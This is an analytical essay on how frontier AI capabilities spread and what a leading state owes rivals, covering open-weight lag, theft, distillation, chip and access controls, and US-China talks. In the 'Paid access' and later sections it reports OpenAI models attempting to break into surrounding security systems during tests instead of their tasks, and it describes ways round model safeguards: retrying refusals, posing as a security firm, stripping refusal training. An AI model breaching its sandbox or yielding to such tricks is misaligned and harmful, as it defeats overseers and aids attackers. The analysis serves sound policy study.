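OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models similarly capable in those tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later pointed out that this applied only to an early version of Mythos Preview. The April version was much better at developing exploits, but the difference hardly showed on several older tests because both models scored close to the maximum. Even so, OpenAI had nearly caught up without needing to steal anything.

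A developer that catches up independently needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but it need not be trying to build a weapon. According to The Decoder, AISI sees cyber skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work without supervision. To keep rivals from acquiring cyber skill, a government would have to prevent those general improvements too, and it can do little about them except restrict rivals' access to those inputs.

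One rough measure of how fast AI abilities spread is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. This is also a rough measure of China's lag, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous November and December.

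Cyber skills have a different lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese models with earlier American ones. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on short tasks, but on whole networks it only matched one released almost seven months before. AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* support that caution:

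| What the test measured | Published | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, models from January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
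| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lag in cyber capabilities may have widened again after July, but AISI and Epoch use different tests, which could explain the change. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities, since developers can train on similar questions. In some comparisons using private tests, the general gap is nearly twice the public figure. Comparing release dates probably understates the leader's advantage, because a company can use a model internally before announcing it.

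A follower that stays four months behind the leader can still fall further behind in ability, because the gap depends on how fast models are improving as well as on the lag. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks about 71 percent as long as the leader's. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which lowers the figure to about 55 percent.

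For a poorly defended target, though, it matters more when the follower reaches a dangerous level than when it draws even. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model released in July 2026, and its maker planned to publish the weights that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of the model by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The results can support calling the Chinese models either close behind or far behind. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, a hundred days after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never reached the most serious level of attack, which the best models reached in about half.

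### Theft and distillation

Thieves who copy a model's weights get nearly all of its capabilities without having to train it, though they still need computers to run it and people who can set it up. When China copied stealth aircraft, it had the drawings but lacked much of the engineers' unwritten knowledge. A model's weights already contain the results of that knowledge. But the thieves don't learn how to make the next model, so a single theft closes the gap for perhaps a few months unless they can repeat it.

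There is little public evidence of such thefts. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China. He took designs rather than model weights. Governments can help companies screen staff and detect foreign spies, and can set security standards, but, as with EternalBlue, the owner may not notice a theft.

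Distillation lets a developer acquire much of the ability of someone else's model without breaking into the owner's systems. The developer puts a large number of questions to the model and trains its own on the answers. This takes a reasonably good model to start from, chips for the training and many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and published little that outsiders could check. But its figures show why the practice is hard to stop, because they average under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily match.

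A distilled model is trained on another model's answers, so it learns best the skills those answers demonstrate. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber exploits. This would make sense if safeguards on American models blocked most answers about exploits, leaving little to copy, but nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, safeguards meant to stop criminals also slow the spread of dangerous skills to rival developers.

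### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them immediately. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but retrying a few times overcame the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation.

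Running such a model can be very cheap. AISI put the cost of one full-length attempt on a simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. At that price an attacker could afford many failed attempts. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

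There are also good reasons to publish weights. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending data to a supplier, and researchers, including some at AISI, need the weights to study how to make models safer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a defence that works once can protect millions of others. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

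Developers also say that the capabilities they release are already available elsewhere. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable in biology as possible and found that another open model already scored at or near its level. It concluded that the release might add a little to the danger but would not advance the frontier. This is the arms dealer's excuse that Christensen examined, except that OpenAI checked whether it was true before relying on it. However, several developers could each pass that test in turn while together steadily increasing the capability of the models anyone can download.

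The leading state has little control over the spread of capabilities through open models, because foreign companies now make the strongest ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, though they were well below those of the best closed American models. Washington can test open models and warn companies about them. It could also restrict their use at home, but that would not affect copies elsewhere. The voluntary American system for reviewing new models reportedly does not cover open ones.

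### Chips

Chips are the one physical input to advanced AI that a government can stop at a border. A few companies, nearly all American, design the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with machines from a handful of suppliers. A country without these chips can't easily train a leading model or run one for many users at once.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The American firm Nvidia designed weaker versions that met the limits, and in October 2023 the government tightened the rules to catch those too. The main steps after that went in both directions:

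| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces worldwide limits on chip exports and a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | It cancels the January rule before most of it applies |
| July–August 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
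| December 2025 | Trump says that China may buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 percent |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts reviewing H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal |

It is hard to argue both that a chip is too dangerous for China to have and that a payment of a quarter of its price makes the sale acceptable. A respectable argument for selling is that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it catch up. Chinese officials seem to have agreed, since they discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. Smugglers also weaken the controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

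Followers also need fewer chips than leaders did. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 in 2025 took about eleven times as much computing as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. The Chinese model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. Chip controls seem more likely to limit how many copies of a model a rival can run, and how soon the rival can take the lead, than to prevent it from matching last year's models.

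### Paid access

Most people use closed models over the internet, sending requests to the developer's computers and getting answers back. The model itself stays on those computers. Users need little more than an account, but the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut people off, which gives it much more control than an arms exporter has after a delivery.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work. Roughly one in twelve succeeded, and an attacker can keep trying until the company notices. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, but it released Astra itself widely two days after announcing the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections on that release as significantly stronger.

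On 12 June 2026 the American government used export law to order Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

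A report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the government's order. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but said this order had followed no transparent process. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived foreign attackers of almost nothing. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it was justified.

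The controls lasted less than three weeks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the reported technique. The company also agreed to work with the government on rules for future models and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls. In his statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he also ended the licence requirement for "deemed exports", the term under American law for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

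No earlier weapon in this history gave a state the power to withdraw it from every user in the world within hours. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, after its use, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Countries that fear losing access have more reason to develop a substitute or to rely on open models that nobody can switch off.

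### What attackers and novices have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told the model that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Some of the model's output was false, including passwords that didn't work.

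The attackers were probably skilled professionals with a government behind them, so this case does not prove that AI puts powerful attacks in anyone's hands, though people often cite it as proof. It does show that AI can save such professionals a great deal of labour. The attackers used paid access, and Anthropic caught them because it could see what they were doing. It could not have seen what a group was doing with an open model on its own computers.

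A case Anthropic reported in August 2025 is better evidence about non-state actors. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic thought one person with AI had done what might otherwise have taken a team. Both reports come from the company whose product the attackers used, and both concern models much weaker than those of late 2026.

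The evidence for biology is stronger than case reports. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, so the main result was no detectable benefit from AI.

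Because almost everyone in both groups failed, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled success or reduced it by a quarter. The trial is good evidence that the mid-2025 models participants used did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about later models. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax suggests that laboratory skill is an obstacle, but nobody has yet measured how much of that skill a late-2026 model can supply.

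### How far the comparison with weapons holds

On the day Washington lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison fits some of the worry about what others might do with the models, but it doesn't fit how they spread very well. A state has to enrich uranium or make plutonium for every bomb it builds, while a second copy of an AI model costs almost nothing. The Gillis argued that modern weapons are too complex to copy easily, but an AI model is a file, and complexity doesn't make a file hard to copy.

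Most uses of AI are also civilian. An export control on fighter aircraft affects a few air forces, whereas Anthropic said the June order meant recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. An observer can't easily tell whether a model is for finding flaws to repair or flaws to attack, since the same model may do both.

The first holder of an advanced AI capability may be a company rather than a state. The American government owned the Manhattan Project, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to build and when to sell it, except where the government can compel them. They can also refuse government requests. Thomas and colleagues report that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Any duty to consider the spread of these models therefore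 falls partly on companies, which must satisfy investors and, unlike states, have no citizens to protect.

The need for computers and skill slows the spread of AI more than anything else, much as Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity would predict. A government that wants AI throughout its armed forces needs data centres, secure networks and officers who have learned when to trust it. This need limits cyber attacks on weak targets much less. At AISI's prices, a thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000, which many criminal gangs could afford.

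An AI model can also do harm that nobody ordered. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test. OpenAI later put GPT-5.6 Sol through similar tests without its usual safeguards, and in 56 percent of them the model tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. Unlike guarding a bomb, guarding a model requires restraining it as well as keeping people away from it.

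Defenders can prevent some AI attacks by repairing software flaws in advance, an option they never had against a nuclear bomb. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair flaws before similar open models arrive. That lag may be only four to seven months, and repairs help only those who install them. Many of WannaCry's victims had not installed the available repair.

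## What a state that leads in AI owes, and when

American companies lead Chinese ones in AI by months, and no AI system has yet proved decisive in war. The debate about what the United States should do with its lead is mostly about a later system that might give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a lead large enough for the holder to secure the outcomes it prefers against all rivals, and to keep doing so. Writers disagree about how likely this is, whether a rival would try to stop it, and whether anyone could verify compliance with an agreement to prevent it. These disagreements have led to six positions, ranging from racing for the lead to giving the technology away.

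### Win the lead, then bargain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work) to give a decisive military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He thought that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation. Byrnes had similar hopes for the atomic monopoly in 1945.

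The plan works only if the American lead is large enough that China accepts it has lost and lasts long enough for the two countries to finish negotiating, and if China does not attack in the meantime. The American government has adopted at least the first part of the plan, seeking a lead. Its AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His reported remarks included no plan to trade any of that lead for limits.

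### Prevent the spread and threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose combining non-proliferation with deterrence. Governments would track advanced chips, guard model weights and require safeguards in models, mainly to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals. Great powers would deter one another by threatening sabotage. A state that tried to build superintelligence alone could expect its rivals to disable the project by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing it. The three call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

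Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals being able to find and stop each other's projects. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this ability would last. Better algorithms and chips reduce the need for huge data centres, so rivals would eventually have no obvious target to attack. If companies also became very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think such a regime could gain time, but leave open whether the time would be worth the danger.

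The two halves of the strategy also conflict, because security that stops a thief from copying a model will often stop a saboteur from wrecking it.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA quotes the essay in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

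### Restraint that rivals can see

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could do if it did pull far ahead. They use "trampling" for using AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" for a policy of not doing so even when it would be easy. Restraint in this sense does not require anyone to slow down. Their argument is mainly about American safety:

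1. A rival may come to believe that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and might use it to destroy the rival's government.
2. If that fear is strong enough, the rival may prefer to attack while it still can.
3. Such a war would cost the United States a great deal even if it won.
4. The United States therefore gains by making it believable that it would not trample anyone.

The promise is hard to make believable for two reasons. A promise that binds a state today may not bind it once it is overwhelmingly powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Governments and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise may not outlast the people who made it. They call this the type shift problem.

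Governments usually back up their promises by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest examine four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the leader bears it | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | A dominant state may no longer care what others think |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making models obey rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
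| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible | At once, with repayment if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third country | The sum may be too small, or the leader may seize it back |

In the model, the rival can't tell whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. Let D be what an aggressive leader would gain by trampling the rival, and m what it would lose by breaking its promise. The promise holds only if m is at least as large as D. If D is 100 and m is 30, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits, then breaks it. Giving up the 30 in advance doesn't help the rival tell which kind of leader it faces, because an aggressive leader could do the same and still gain 70 while avoiding an early war.

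Patell and Guest themselves raise the most serious objection to the strategy. An aggressive leader has more to gain from looking harmless than a restrained one does, so it has a strong reason to copy whatever a restrained leader does.

They answer that rivals are unlikely to be certain about any of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 20 if it attacked first. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. Say it sees a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get one, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives a 29 percent chance of being trampled, so the rival attacks. If visible restraint lowers the chance of abuse from 60 to 40 percent, the result falls just below 20 percent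 and the rival waits. A rival that was sure the United States would get a decisive advantage would need far more reassurance, because the chance of abuse itself would have to fall below 20 percent.

Several of the proposed measures are fairly ordinary. The government could have companies write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike. It would have to write the law to cover attacks run by AI, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill could have missed such attacks because it covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

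Other measures are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its commitments. Engineers might build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, though each side would try to fool the sensors that detect an attack. Patell and Guest admit that no American government would accept these measures today.

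They also discuss making trampling impossible by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Even a model that did refuse might help invent a new material or drone that a general could misuse without the model's help, or help train a successor that wouldn't refuse.

Restraint affects the spread of AI indirectly. Patell and Guest mention that a frightened rival might develop AI recklessly to keep up, so reassurance could weaken one motive for copying and stealing, though it would do nothing about criminals. The measures also work best before the gap in power opens, because a country that can still retaliate is more likely to believe a promise than one that no longer can.

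### The argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a mistake even for the winner. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. A state races if it mainly tries to reach AGI first, which in practice means accepting less safety to move faster.

They grant most of what advocates of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible and might bring a decisive advantage. A race would still make several disasters more likely. AI systems might escape human control, a small group might use them to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war. The risk of nuclear war would also grow. AI could help an attacker find hidden submarines and missile launchers, and a government that feared losing its deterrent might keep its nuclear forces ready to launch at short notice. Faster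 military decisions would also leave leaders less time to talk to each other.

Advocates reply that safety research advances along with AI, so going slowly gains little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of this research consists of tests for when a model is too dangerous to use, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Some of the necessary work is political, and laws and treaties take time however capable AI becomes.

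They then argue that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates suppose, though they don't claim it is unlikely. A slightly better model would probably not be enough, so the winner would need to be many steps ahead. Theft makes that hard, and they put AI companies at only level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the best-equipped states. A losing state could also turn to sabotage. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that a huge gap did open, the leader would be at greater risk of losing control of its own systems.

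They sum this up with payoffs for one of two states. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes:

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Under the advocates' figures, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Under the revised figures, it should race only if its rival does, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

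That leaves the argument open to the strong objection that the rival may race anyway. Taken literally, the revised figures favour holding back only if the rival has less than a two-in-three chance of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's own choice affects its rival's. This reply has some force. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of racing when the United States races and 70 percent when it doesn't, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 1.2, even though the rival will probably race in both cases.

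But the result also depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation would work well. If the value stays at 3, racing is at least as good as holding back against any rival. The paper's evidence that no race had begun is also becoming dated. In 2025 that evidence included modest government spending and engineers moving freely between countries, but by late 2026 American officials were openly describing a competition for supremacy. The paper makes a good case for finding out whether a rival would hold back, which is stronger than its case for holding back before knowing.

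### Confidence-building first

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory think governments are still working out what they want from military AI, and that the time for arms control "may not be now". They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or a hotline, that reduce misreading between rivals without limiting weapons. Meanwhile, they say, AI researchers should help invent the verification methods a later treaty would need.

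Their main reason is that inspectors have nothing to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody can yet examine a model's weights and prove to a sceptical foreigner what the model will do. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

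Confidence-building doesn't require either side to give anything up, so governments can begin at once. For the same reason, it won't keep armed forces from coming to depend on the technology while the researchers work, as they came to depend on multiple warheads. Fujimoto and Benz seem right about what diplomats can achieve today, but their position would be stronger if it included a date for moving on to limits.

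### Open release as a check on monopoly

Some people fear a monopoly on AI more than its spread. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that publishing model weights would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them.

Theodore Hall reasoned in much the same way when he passed atomic secrets to Moscow. Open release has to meet the same conditions, above all that wider possession would restrain the monopolist without doing similar harm. But Hall gave the secrets to one government, whereas a published model is available to every government and criminal gang at once. Publication might not even break the monopoly, because a state with far more chips can run many more copies of the same model and train its successor first.

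The argument holds for models whose worst uses people can already defend against, since many people benefit from these models and no single company controls them. It fails for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because a balance of power does not restrain someone who wants mass death.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they announced no agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

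Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still called it AI. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

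The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

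That account is the only source for the military part. VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi saying only that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation, or would have to approve each strike. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

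The idea is still worth pursuing. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which researchers had five language models play national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most of them, on rare occasions, chose violent or even nuclear action. Those models are several generations old, but a later study of twelve newer ones found similar behaviour.

None of these agreements commits either country to anything on the spread of AI, such as guarding weights, holding back open models or limiting exports. The rule on human control concerns use, so an army could follow it with a stolen model. The dialogue might lead to shared tests that help both governments spot a model too dangerous to publish, and they could use the incident channel to warn each other that criminals had stolen one. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington acted on its own to limit the spread by tightening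 China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Negotiating with a lead of months

Assume, as before, that talks take two years and verification another, and that a state bargaining from strength must finish both before its rival catches up. Suppose also that a decisive AI capability arrives in January 2029. Nobody knows the real date, but the sum works in the same way for any other:

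| Lead over the nearest rival | Latest date to open talks |
|---|---|
| Four months | May 2026 |
| Seven months | August 2026 |
| One year | January 2027 |
| Two years | January 2028 |

Most measured lags in general and cyber ability are between four and seven months, so on this assumption the United States has already missed the date. The September dialogue does not count as a start, since neither government has proposed limits for it to discuss. If the capability arrives two years later, the dates also fall two years later, and a government that began now would have time to spare.

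Those lags describe today's models, and a company may be further ahead with a model it has not released. The lead could also grow quickly if AI starts doing most AI research. That would make Aschenbrenner's hope of bargaining from strength plausible again, but it would also create the large, rapid shift in power that makes rivals consider attacking first.

A lead of a few months has one diplomatic advantage. The United States and China are close to equal, as the Cold War superpowers were when they first limited their missiles, so neither would have to accept lasting inferiority. A short lead is a poor reason to delay talks, because it gives the leading state little bargaining power, and that state is unlikely to gain more unless the gap widens dangerously.

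### The best case for waiting

A defender of deferral can accept all this and still object to limits now. The strongest version of the case runs as follows:

1. AI is changing so fast that a limit written today would probably restrict the wrong thing.
2. Nobody can verify a limit on what models can do, so an honest state would keep it and a dishonest one might not.
3. A leader that slows down while its rival carries on may lose the lead.

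The second step is the hardest to answer. To trust an agreement, China would have to believe that the American models it knew about were harmless and that there were no others. Patell and Guest think both claims would be extremely difficult to verify. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse requests, so a model that passed inspection could be dangerous within days. Ruling out secret models might mean tracking most of the large computing centres in the country. Military and civilian AI also look alike and have many uses, which puts AI in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone for arms control.

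Simple arithmetic supports the third step. If the leader is four months ahead and pauses for six months while its rival continues at the same pace, the rival ends up two months ahead. The rival might slow down without a leader to copy, but a government could hardly count on that.

Together, these points refute the demand that the United States alone stop developing advanced AI. They are much weaker against an offer to limit something if China does the same, because the United States loses nothing if China refuses. They also don't justify neglecting verification. Special hardware that could restrict what AI chips do may take several years to develop, so a government that intends to negotiate in 2030 should pay for the engineering now. Armed forces and businesses are building the same general models into everything they do, which makes dangerous uses harder to tell apart from harmless ones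 each year. It therefore makes little sense to wait for the technology to settle.

### What a leader can do alone

Much of what a first holder might owe does not depend on a rival at all:

| Duty | Dependence on others | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model weights and training methods | None | Before training produces anything worth stealing |
| Test models and restrict dangerous functions | None, though foreign models weaken the effect | Before release |
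| Decide whether to publish weights | None | Before publication, since nobody can reverse it |
| Keep people in charge of its own nuclear decisions | None | Now |
| Warn of incidents and share testing methods | A willing partner, but little loss if the partner fails | Now |
| Limit autonomous weapons that bring a real advantage | Reciprocity | Before armed forces come to depend on them |
| Cap the training of advanced models | Reciprocity and verification | Before a decisive lead opens |

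As with EternalBlue, the state's first duty is secure custody. A state that leaves its companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale can't claim that the spread of their models was beyond its control. The deferral view doesn't excuse weak security, because better security protects the lead that the view's supporters want to keep.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count theft of AI models among the reasons nobody is likely to get a decisive advantage. If the United States made theft impossible, it could pull further ahead in secret, and China would have more to fear. Weak security is still a bad remedy, because it lets in criminals as well as foreign governments. The United States instead has reason to keep how its models work secret while being open about how the government may use them, along the lines Patell and Guest suggest.

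Access rules are nearly as clear. A state with nuclear weapons and a large army does not need a model that teaches amateurs to make a virus, so Meselson's case against cheap weapons applies almost unchanged. A government can require companies to remove or restrict that ability on its own. Restricting models' hacking abilities is harder, because defenders need the same skills. Giving defenders the strongest models early uses the lead for something other than domination, since fixing the flaws they find protects foreign users too.

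The leading state should negotiate limits on AI development and useful military systems rather than adopt them alone, because an army that gave up autonomous drones by itself might lose soldiers to an enemy that had kept them. In the meantime, the leader owes its rivals a serious offer, early enough for them to accept, and some care not to make acceptance impossible. It should not, for example, threaten to use AI to overthrow the Chinese government, which would be the modern equivalent of flaunting the atomic bomb during negotiations.

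### When a company holds the capability

The American government did not build the leading models, but it still owes most of what it would owe if it had, because it can regulate the companies, control their exports and decide what its armed forces buy. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. So a chief executive who boasts about superintelligence may alarm a foreign army, whatever the President intends.

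Private ownership also changes which duties depend on reciprocity. A company that delays a model for more testing can complain that its competitors won't do the same, so its duty seems to depend on reciprocity. The government's duty does not, because Congress can require the same tests and security of every developer in the country on the same day, and no American company would lose ground to another. Foreign competition would remain, but a requirement to secure model weights hardly helps a foreign competitor.

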